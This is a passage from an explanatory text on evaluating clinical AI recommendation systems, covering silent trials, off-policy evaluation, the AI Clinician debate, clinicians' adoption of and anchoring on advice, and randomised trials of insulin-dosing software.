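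Reviewers should also see some cases where the system and the doctor agreed, because both can be wrong. In the 1,000 cases above, suppose reviewers accept the system's choice in 40% of a sample of disagreements and 97% of a sample of agreements. Weighting those rates by the 120 disagreements and 880 agreements gives an overall acceptance rate of about 90%. Without the sample of agreements, the researchers would have to assume that every agreement was acceptable.

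### Why patients who match do better

Mild cases are often both easier to treat and easier to agree on, so patients whose treatment happened to match the hidden recommendation may do better than the rest even if the recommended treatment was no better than the alternative.

Suppose 4% of mild patients and 40% of severe patients die, whichever treatment they receive. Doctors match the system for 90% of the mild patients, whose care is routine, and for half of the severe ones:

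| | Treatment matched | Deaths | Treatment differed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 450 | 18 | 50 | 2 |
| Severe | 250 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| All | 700 | 118 (17%) | 300 | 102 (34%) |

Patients are twice as likely to die when their treatment differs from the recommendation, although following it would have saved nobody. This is *confounding*, because severity affects both whether the treatment matches the recommendation and whether the patient dies. Comparing only patients of the same severity removes the effect here. Real records capture severity only partly, and a doctor may depart from the usual treatment because of something she saw at the bedside.

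Studies of recorded treatment often report that models and doctors agree more closely on patients who did well. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, trained a model on 13,762 intensive-care patients. Its recommendations closely resembled the doctors' prescriptions for patients who survived, but much less so for those who died. The doctors' departures from the model may have done harm, but dying patients also need unusual treatment, which could explain the difference.

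*Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma*, from August 2026, compares how patients fared when their treatment did and did not match a model's advice on whether to continue the drug rituximab. It acknowledges that nobody can observe what the other choice would have done. When judging individual recommendations, it counts advice to continue the drug in the model's favour if the cancer progressed, whether or not the patient received the drug. It takes progression on the drug to show that the patient was at high risk, and progression without the drug to show that the drug might have helped. This can test whether the model identifies high-risk patients, but not whether the drug benefits them.

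Outcomes in a silent trial are easier to interpret when few people receive the intervention. In a trial described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials allocated rental assistance as before. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Only 12 had received assistance, so this figure mainly reflects what happens without help and is a reasonable test of the model's risk predictions. The researchers planned a randomised trial to learn whether assistance would have kept people housed.

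### Off-policy evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of one policy, here the doctors', to estimate how patients would have fared under another. The most common form, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. If $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors choose action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy does, the patient's weight is

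$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Its main weakness is that it may depend on only a few patients. If the new policy always recommends a single action at each step, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctors depart from it. As *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out, most weights are then zero unless the policy closely resembles what doctors already do. For example, if doctors decide every four hours for three days and match the policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, only about 16 patients in 10,000 will be treated as the policy recommends throughout. The method also assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, so it does not remove hidden confounding.

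*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how fragile such estimates can be, using data on drug treatment to prevent clots in 44,894 South Korean stroke patients. An importance sampling estimate would have been based on the equivalent of about 94 patients (0.21%). Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward from each action if the new policy makes all later decisions.

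By this method, a policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048) when the reward was based mainly on disability after three months. Penalising early deterioration raised the advantage to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the disability and deterioration predicted from each patient's condition on admission, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.291).

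Rhee concludes that the original reward partly measured how ill patients were on admission. However, subtracting an amount fixed on admission lowers both policies' scores equally, so a perfect evaluation would give the same difference as before. The fall in that difference therefore suggests that the evaluation had not adjusted properly for severity. The new reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which may explain some of the change. Either way, the first result was too unstable to justify changing patients' treatment.

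### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known argument about such evidence concerns the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it to maximise survival rather than to infer what doctors prefer (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers divided the records of 17,083 patients into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. They estimated that the AI Clinician's policy was better than the doctors', and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

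In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that in most runs of the published evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to cases in which the software and the doctor differ. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of software that would have treated the patient differently.

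Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with treatment within one block, so the block's average looks normal. Software could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. When they built their own version from 5,366 patients, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure.

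In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explained their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give on average. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a small part of the data and a single hand-picked patient.

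The last objections are fair, and the rebuilt version is weak evidence about the original. But the explanation of the no-drug score supports the main criticism, because it confirms that the method can rank a policy that would kill patients above their doctors. The AI Clinician's higher vasopressor doses rule out the simplest form of that bias, but not other forms. Komorowski and colleagues accept that "little inference can be drawn" where the two policies differ, and better advice could make a difference only there. They also say that the system needs prospective testing before anyone uses it on patients.

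The AI Clinician's developers tried to limit the problem by restricting the system to actions that doctors take fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The restriction excludes bizarre advice, but few patients will have received a whole series of treatments that doctors choose 5% of the time.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), another study of sepsis treatment, avoids statistical off-policy evaluation because it could give a good score to a policy of never treating critically ill patients. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 perspective, still recommends off-policy evaluation for choosing between models, and a silent trial as a separate check before a randomised trial.

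### Learning what counts as good sepsis care from discharge notes

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that does infer preferences, using the summaries doctors write when a patient's hospital stay ends. A language model used each summary to score the stay from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons between patients, fitted a reward function to these with a Bradley–Terry model, and used the reward function to train a policy for fluids and vasopressors. The data covered 25,370 intensive-care stays.

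Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. Their weighted kappa with the language model was 0.910, against 0.917 with each other. This is good evidence that the model scores the summaries as clinicians do. The clinicians were not asked to judge the policy's doses, so the result does not show that they would choose those doses.

To evaluate the policy, Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the recommended ones. After adjustment for age, initial severity and other factors, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death and 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. Distance from the doses recommended by policies trained on survival was about as strongly associated with death, but less strongly associated with days alive and free of organ support. Both patterns also appeared,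 more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

The researchers say that these are associations, not causal effects. Patients whose treatment differed greatly from the policy's recommendations had usually received much more fluid and vasopressor, so the difference partly reflects how much treatment a patient needed. Adjusting for initial severity cannot account for a patient who deteriorates on the second day, receives high doses and dies.

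Tan and colleagues included a policy that chose doses at random, and it showed only weak or inconsistent associations. But random doses are, on average, as far from very low doses as from very high ones, so this control would not reveal a bias towards low doses. A policy that gave every patient minimal treatment would be a better control. If distance from that policy predicted death just as well, the system's own result would be little evidence of what it had learned from the notes.

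Tan and colleagues call for silent deployment as part of the next stage of testing. It would show whether the 48 measurements that the policy uses arrive in time and how often intensive-care doctors independently choose its doses. But the doctors would still decide who received high doses, so comparing the outcomes of patients whose treatment did and did not match the policy would be no more reliable than it is with old records.

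## What adoption and rejection by working experts show

A silent trial cannot show whether experts would use a system's recommendations, because the experts never see them. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), cancer specialists in Toronto chose between machine and human treatment plans, first as an exercise and then for patients about to start treatment. They chose the machine's plans less often for these patients than in the exercise.

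### Radiotherapy plans in Toronto

A radiotherapy plan sets the direction and strength of the beams so that the tumour receives a high dose and nearby organs a low one. At the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre, a specialist therapist usually draws it up. The program in the study learned from the plans of 99 men the centre had already treated for prostate cancer. UHN (2021), the hospital network that runs the centre, says the program uses thousands of features from patients' scans to find the earlier patients most like a new one, and infers his plan from theirs.

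In the simulation, seven oncologists compared a machine plan with the human plan for each of 50 patients who had already been treated. In the second phase, nine oncologists did the same for 50 patients who were about to start treatment, and each patient received the plan his oncologist chose. The oncologists applied the same criteria in both phases and did not know which plan was the machine's.

Overall, the oncologists judged 89% of the machine plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them to the human plan. Between the simulation and real care, acceptability changed little, from 92% to 86%, but the share of machine plans they chose fell from 83% to 61%. Hospital Healthcare gives a p-value of 0.02 for this fall. With 50 patients in each phase, the true fall could be from about 5 to 39 percentage points. The range would probably be wider if it allowed for each oncologist judging several patients.

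### Why oncologists chose fewer machine plans

Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, quotes McIntosh and colleagues' conclusion that the main cause was a change in how physicians perceived machine plans and in their preference for them. McIntosh and colleagues do not think the plans themselves changed. Thomas Purdie, the senior author, suggests that physicians may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake.

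Their best evidence is that the machine plans were as good in real care as in the simulation. Alejandro Berlin, another of the researchers, said in a talk covered by UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022) that the machine plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases. In those cases, oncologists chose it 92% of the time in the simulation but only 71% of the time in real care.

Combining Berlin's figures with the overall shares also gives a rough estimate for cases where the human plan was better, based on only about ten patients in each phase. Oncologists chose the human plan in about half of these cases in the simulation and in nearly 80% in real care. They chose the human plan more often in real care whether or not it was better, so they had not simply become worse at judging plans.

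The oncologists could still guess where a plan came from, so blinding did not rule out a bias against machines. *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (Bassett, 2021) reports that the researchers linked choices of the inferior plan to where the oncologists believed it came from. Two of the nine oncologists accounted for most of the preference for human plans.

Habit is another possibility. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Purdie said that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before.

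The fall could also have happened without anyone changing their mind, because the second phase involved more oncologists. If nine oncologists shared the patients equally, and seven still chose machine plans 83% of the time while two newcomers never did, the overall share would be 65%, close to the 61% observed. Oncologists do differ this much. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, two of four oncologists almost never preferred the AI plans, while the other two often did. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists judged the same eight tumours near the edge of the lung. One preferred the automated plan for five tumours and the other for three, although both found every automated plan acceptable.

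Researchers could isolate the effect of responsibility by asking a second oncologist, who is not treating the patient, to choose blind between the same two plans. Each oncologist would be the treating oncologist for some patients and the second oncologist for others, so neither the patients nor the mix of oncologists could explain a difference in choices between the two roles.

The reluctance did not last. Berlin said that in later routine use for more than 100 patients, oncologists chose machine plans about 80% of the time. By then these plans were part of the centre's standard care, so oncologists may have begun to favour them out of habit.

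### Swiss votes and survey answers

Researchers can seldom check hypothetical choices against real ones, because they rarely know what information the real decision-makers had. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) examines an exception. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration. In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of those municipalities about invented applicants with the same attributes. They compared how much each attribute affected the chance of rejection in the survey and in the real votes.

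The best version of the survey showed two applicants side by side and asked for a verdict on each. Its estimates of 21 effects differed from the real ones by an average of 2 percentage points. In the real votes, the rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar applicants from the Netherlands, and this version reproduced that difference almost exactly.

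Origin was the main influence on the real votes and most other effects were small, so the average error is a lenient measure. Another version, which described one applicant at a time, much as the leaflets had, found no clear effect of origin, yet its average error was only 4 points.

Even the best version underestimated how often voters rejected applicants, implying a rate of 21% when the real rate was 37%. More than half of its respondents accepted every applicant they saw. A preference model could fail in the same way. Suppose doctors are stricter about every dose in real life than in a survey, and by the same amount. The difference cancels out when they compare two doses, so a model fitted to their comparisons could predict which dose they would give but not how often they would start insulin at all.

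The Toronto oncologists' choices changed even though they were comparing two plans. If the researchers' explanation is right, the oncologists gave more weight to who had made the plan once a patient's care depended on it. Swiss voters had no such responsibility, and *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites theoretical reasons to expect that stated intentions predict behaviour less well when the personal risk is high. The Swiss result may therefore overstate how well stated choices predict behaviour in medicine.

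The choice of participants also mattered. When Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a university in Zurich, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared and the largest error was 28 points. Researchers studying endocrinologists' preferences should therefore be wary of surveying medical students instead.

### Agreement and influence

In everyday use, doctors usually know that a recommendation comes from software. Hospitals can easily record the *adoption rate*, the share of displayed recommendations that doctors follow. This rate is a poor measure of whether the software has inferred doctors' preferences, because it counts both recommendations they would have chosen anyway and those they followed because the software influenced them.

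Suppose 60% of doctors would choose a certain insulin dose unaided, and 77% choose it when the software recommends it. The adoption rate is 77%, but only the 60% is evidence that the software knew what doctors prefer. The other 17 points are influence. If nobody moves away from the recommended dose on seeing it, the share of doctors who changed their choice, out of those who would have differed, is

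$$\frac{0.77 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.425,$$

or about two in five.

Some doctors might move away from the recommended dose when they see the software recommend it, for example because they distrust the software. If 5% of all doctors do this, then 22% must have moved towards the dose to produce the same 77%. The two percentages alone are consistent with anything from 17% moving towards the dose and none away, to 40% moving towards it and 23% away. The 17 points are therefore the net effect, and the number of doctors affected may be much larger.

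The software's advice can influence doctors because they anchor on it or because they learn something useful from it. This influence may benefit patients, though only a trial that measures their outcomes can show that. Even if it does, it makes adoption hard to interpret. When adoption rises over time, as it did for one insulin-dosing system, the advice may have improved, or doctors may have stopped checking it. If developers retrain the software on the doses doctors gave after seeing its advice, it will also learn some of its own earlier recommendations as though doctors had preferred them independently.

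### Three ways to separate them

The simplest method is to record the doctor's choice before showing the recommendation. For doses, researchers can then calculate how far the doctor moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}.$$

If a doctor would give 10 units, sees a recommendation of 14 and then orders 12, her weight on the advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she follows it fully. It is undefined when her first choice equals the recommendation. Writing down a first choice may make her more reluctant to change it, so the method can understate how much the advice would influence her in ordinary use.

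Alternatively, researchers can decide at random whether each case comes with a recommendation. The doctor then doesn't have to commit to a decision before seeing the recommendation. The difference in decisions between the two groups of cases measures the recommendations' net influence, but it doesn't show which decisions changed. A doctor may also apply what she learned from earlier recommendations to later cases without one, which would shrink the difference.

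In the third design, researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice. Doctors who follow good advice may simply agree with it, but doctors have little reason to choose a clearly bad option unless they saw it recommended. A few will choose it without seeing the advice, so the experiment still needs cases where none is given. Researchers can give wrong advice only for invented or simulated patients, and other experts should confirm beforehand that it is wrong.

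*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with six clinicians and 216 prostate cancer patients. The researchers randomly assigned patients to clinicians and randomised which of two models' charts appeared on the left. Every clinician saw both charts, so the experiment is a blinded comparison and can't measure the influence of advice.

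The charts showed which features had most affected each model's prediction of ten-year survival. The researchers had constrained one model to follow patterns that most of five surveyed clinicians expected, such as that a more advanced cancer stage should never raise predicted survival. Yet the six clinicians in the experiment picked the constrained model only 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41% to 54%). They were more likely to pick it when the two models' explanations differed more. Experts can therefore endorse a general rule without noticing, or minding, when a model breaks it for a particular patient.

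### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose antidepressants in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios came without advice, and the other 12 showed a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, deliberately making one wrong for every two that were right.

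Five experts in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician picked. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically clear. The average fell furthest, to 0.262, when the wrong advice came with a list of the patient features behind it.

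Wrong advice lowered the average score by 0.058, which means it changed roughly one decision in six if clinicians who followed it scored 0 and would otherwise have scored the average of 0.357. The same calculation for correct advice gives about one in 25, though chance could explain that. Over all 12 advised scenarios, the average was 0.356, about the same as without advice. The clinicians rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than correct advice, at 3.40 against 3.52 out of 5, but they were about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

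Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians more familiar with machine learning used the advice less but rated it more useful. The 45 who said they were extremely familiar chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. However, picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. The researchers recruited mainly through social media over two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card, so some of this group may not have read the cases carefully. Careless answers would dilute the measured effect of advice on the other participants.

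### Doses in intensive care

There is no agreed right dose for treating sepsis, so researchers measure how much advice changes the dose doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients each on a computer. Each doctor saw no advice for some patients, and for others saw the doses other doctors had given, a dose from the AI Clinician, or that dose with an explanation.

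Doctors' fluid doses differed from those given to the same patients without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw AI advice, 85 when they saw AI advice with an explanation, and 70 when they saw other doctors' doses. These averages count increases and decreases alike as positive, so they would be above zero even if advice had no effect. The 70 ml difference was not statistically significant, and part of the 90 ml may also be ordinary variation. The AI's doses also differed in size from the other doctors' doses, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors trust a machine more than their peers.

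Doctors' own accounts were a poor guide to what had influenced them. There was no relation between how useful they said the explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice. Their general attitude to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice either.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic experiment, in which 38 physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. For two of the six patients, the researchers made the advice dangerous by recommending extremely high or low doses. Doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according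 to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which covers the same experiment.

The physicians said they would stop the unsafe advice 83% of the time if a machine were about to carry it out, and the safe advice 29% of the time. They would either stop the unsafe advice or ask for a senior opinion 92% of the time. They caught dangerous advice more reliably than one might expect from the antidepressant results. But the experiment provides little evidence about subtler errors, because an extreme dose is easier to spot than a drug that is a poor choice because of one detail in a patient's history.

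Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a doctor's initial dose and the recommended dose that the doctor moves after seeing the recommendation. They found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. This doesn't prove that the weights were equal, but equal weights would be worrying. A doctor who would give 10 units of insulin, and who moves a quarter of the way towards any advice, would raise her dose to 11 after a recommendation of 14 and to 20 after one of 50. She could refuse the recommendation of 50 as dangerous and still double her dose because of it.

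### Following part of a recommendation

Counting recommendations as followed or overridden can hide much of their effect. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from those records. The researchers chose moments when the software's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

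For each patient, the clinicians could start or increase, stop or reduce, or make no change to fluids and vasopressors. They treated the first patient without advice, and their choices matched the hidden recommendation 33% of the time. They saw the advice for the other three patients and matched it about 42% of the time. The nine-point rise has a margin of error of about 22 points, even before accounting for the fact that each clinician made several decisions. The researchers randomised the order of the patients, but the case without advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the difference.

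The clinicians' spoken reasoning showed four ways of responding to the advice. Seven ignored it throughout. Three either followed it completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but refuse the vasopressor, change the dose, or agree with a treatment but wait to see whether the patient improved without it. By the researchers' coding, the advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions, fully changed 12 and partly influenced the other 15. A simple adoption rate would count most of those 15 as rejections.

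Advice may also have moved clinicians away from their usual choice without moving them to the software's. They matched the majority choice of the study's senior physicians 63% of the time without advice and 50% with it. Of the 36 advised decisions that differed from that choice, only six fully matched the software's. These differences were not statistically significant, but they show why researchers should record the whole decision as well as whether it matched the software's.

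### What an override can mean

Suppose the software recommends 14 units of insulin and the doctor orders 10. The software may have a wrong model of her preferences, perhaps because it gives too little weight to the danger of low blood sugar, and would then need a new reward function. It would not need one if she ordered less because she had information the software lacked, was following a habit, or distrusted software.

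Missing information was a common concern in the sepsis study. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The software had no access to such tests. Researchers can ask a doctor who overrides advice what she knew that was missing from the software's data, then have other doctors judge the case with and without that information, as in a blinded rating study.

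Habit and a real preference are harder to tell apart, because both lead to the same choice repeatedly. Eight of the sepsis clinicians expected the software to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. Some may have had good reasons for that order, while others may just have been used to it. A week after a doctor overrides a recommendation, researchers could show her the recommendation and her usual choice side by side, with the likely effects of each and no sign of which was hers. If she then picks the recommendation, she probably overrode it out of habit, but if she picks her usual choice again, the software's estimate of her preferences is probably wrong.

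To measure distrust of software, researchers can show different doctors the same dose, such as 14 units, and label it at random as coming from software or from a colleague. If doctors accept the dose much more often from a colleague, the software label is reducing adoption. If they reject it equally often from both, the problem is the dose or the information behind it.

Many systems ask doctors who override a recommendation to pick a reason from a list. These lists help find practical problems, such as a dose nobody would order. One sepsis clinician compared a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The software could offer only a few fixed dose levels, so this objection is weak evidence that it had the wrong goal. But a busy doctor may pick whichever reason is quickest to select, and Nagendran and colleagues' results suggest that doctors do not always know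 what influenced them. Hospitals should therefore test the most common reasons with experiments like these before changing the preference model to fit them.

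## Randomised trials

*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested insulin-dosing software on 23 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors accepted 97.8% of its recommendations, and the patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L over a week. But every patient received the software's doses, so nobody knows how far their blood sugar would have fallen without it. Patients in hospital for high blood sugar often improve anyway, because doctors adjust their treatment every day.

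A randomised trial fills that gap by randomly assigning patients to treatment with or without the software. This also removes the confounding by severity that affects silent trials, because any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, whether or not the records capture them. The confidence interval indicates how far chance could have shifted the result.

### Patients, doctors, wards or weeks

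Researchers can randomise patients, experts, whole wards or periods of time. Randomising patients gives the most precise result for a given number of patients, but one doctor may then treat patients in both groups. If she notices that the software raises doses sooner than she does, she may start raising them sooner for everyone. This is called *contamination*. If the software would add 6 percentage points to the share of time patients spend in their target range, but the control group gets half of that improvement through contamination, the measured difference will be only 3 points.

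If researchers randomise doctors instead, each doctor works in only one way, but patients' results cluster by doctor, just as ratings cluster by rater. With $m$ patients per doctor and a within-doctor correlation of $\rho$, the number of patients must rise by the same factor as for ratings, the design effect $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 90 patients per doctor, even a $\rho$ of 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

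Randomising wards also limits the spread of habits between colleagues who work side by side. But in a trial with only six wards, the frailest patients could by chance all be on wards with the software. Alternatively, one ward can use the software in randomly chosen weeks. The staff and the type of patient then stay much the same, but doctors may still apply what they learned from the software in weeks without it.

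### What to compare and whom to count

Comparing the software alone with doctors alone tests the policy itself, while comparing doctors with and without the software tests the tool as a hospital would use it, including overrides, anchoring and delays. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the inferred preferences. That would require a trial in which doctors in both groups use software, with recommendations based on inferred preferences in one group and on something else, such as a published guideline, in the other.

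The *primary endpoint* is the outcome researchers choose in advance to judge the trial by. It can be the patients' health, other experts' ratings of the decisions, or what doctors do with the advice. Choosing it beforehand stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and emphasizing the one that came out well.

The main analysis should normally be by *intention to treat*, which counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they received. Suppose doctors accept the software's doses for 80 patients, who spend 80% of the time in range, and override them for the 20 most difficult patients, who spend 50%. The whole group averages 74%. If a control group with the same mix of patients also averages 74%, the software made no difference, but leaving the 20 difficult patients out of the software group would make the software look 6 points better.

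### Five days of insulin in three hospitals

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, put the software from the 23-patient study into a randomised trial at three hospitals in Shanghai. (A different insulin system, described in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, went through a 16-patient feasibility study without a control group.)

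The software in the trial copies doctors' decisions and has no reward function. Chen and colleagues trained it on the records of 3,275 patients to predict the insulin doses that doctors had ordered. On test data, its doses differed from the recorded ones by 6.9% on average. In a comparison with physicians, it came within one unit of the recorded dose 79% of the time, against 76% for attending physicians and 63% for interns.

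The trial enrolled 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes and assigned 75 to the software and 74 to senior physicians. For five days, the software recommended each patient's insulin for the next 24 hours. Doctors reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds and could reject them, but they adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). Three endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses in the control group. The trial formally compared doctors who had the software with senior doctors who did not, but the doctors rejected so few recommendations that it came close to testing the software alone.

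The primary endpoint was the share of time that a patient's blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, measured by a sensor the patient wore. Doctors set doses from finger-prick tests and did not use the sensor data, so they could not adjust treatment in response to the measurements used for the primary endpoint.

### Not worse, but not shown to be better

Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in range, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points, and patients in the physician group 73.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.8. Sensor data were available for 74 and 70 patients, so the standard error of the difference is

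$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{74} + \frac{16.8^2}{70}} \approx 2.77.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, which gives 2.8 ± 5.4, or −2.6 to 8.2. Ying and colleagues adjusted for the hospital and each patient's initial HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Their adjusted difference is 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

They had decided in advance to call the software *non-inferior* if the interval ruled out a loss of 6 points or more. The interval's lower end is −2.7, so the software passed. The trial would have shown that the software was better only if the whole interval had been above zero. With the software, patients might spend anywhere from about 40 minutes less to almost two hours more in range each day. If the software's true advantage is 2.7 points, a trial would need about 1,200 patients to have an 80% chance of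 detecting it.

A margin of 6 points amounts to nearly an hour and a half a day, and Ying and colleagues do not explain why a loss of that size would be acceptable. This matters little here, because any margin wider than 2.7 points would have led to the same conclusion. A more practical problem is that they planned the trial for a standard deviation of 12 points, and patients varied more than that. With the actual spread, a repeat of the same size would pass only about 58% of the time if the software were exactly as good as the physicians.

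The main report does not state whether the doctors who used the software also treated patients in the control group. If they did, contamination could have made the groups more alike. In a non-inferiority trial, contamination and other lapses that blur the difference between the two treatments make success more likely, so researchers usually add a *per-protocol* analysis, limited to patients who completed the trial as planned. This trial had 68 such patients in each group, and their results were consistent with the main analysis.

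The interval was also calculated as if the control patients were unrelated, although three physicians chose all their doses. The trial compared the software with those three, and other senior physicians might have done better or worse.

### What a health endpoint leaves open

Time in range measures how well a policy works, but it is weak evidence of whether physicians would have chosen that policy. Suppose two policies each keep patients' blood sugar in range 75% of the time. Under the first, it is too high 24% of the time and too low 1%. Under the second, it is too high 20% of the time and too low 5%. The policies have the same time in range, but a doctor who worries about low blood sugar would refuse the second.

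Ying and colleagues reported low readings separately but set no margin for them. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the software and 3.1% with the physicians, and nobody in either group had a severe low. *A randomized clinical trial for meal bolus decision* (2024), which tested an algorithm for mealtime insulin, set a margin of 2 points for time below range. Such a margin brings the trial closer to what doctors care about, though somebody still has to decide how to weigh low readings against high ones.

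A policy that matches physicians' choices can also inherit their mistakes. Suppose senior physicians are slow to raise doses and keep patients in range 74% of the time, when bolder increases would achieve 85%. A perfect copy would also achieve 74% and pass as non-inferior. The Shanghai software learned from doctors' past doses, so a near tie with senior physicians is roughly what a faithful copy would produce, whether those doses were good or bad.

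The adoption rate of 98.9% doesn't show whether the software had learned what physicians prefer, because the trial's design called for doses based on its recommendations and nobody recorded what the doctors would have ordered before seeing those recommendations. The researchers could have tested this with little extra effort by also running the software silently for the control group and comparing its doses with those of the three senior physicians.

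### Counting corrections and overrides

A randomised trial can test inferred preferences directly if its endpoint is what experts do with the recommendations. Researchers could randomly assign forty endocrinologists to one of two versions of the same software, one built on their inferred preferences and the other on a guideline. The screens would look identical. The endpoints would be how often the doctors override a recommended dose, how far they change it, and whether they choose to keep the software after the trial.

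Anchoring affects both groups in such a trial, so the difference between their override rates is better evidence than either rate alone. But anchoring can also make that difference smaller than the real difference in preference. Suppose doctors would choose the first version's dose unaided 60% of the time and the second's 50%, and that 40% of those who would have chosen differently accept the recommendation when they see it. Adoption is then 76% and 70%, a difference of six points instead of ten.

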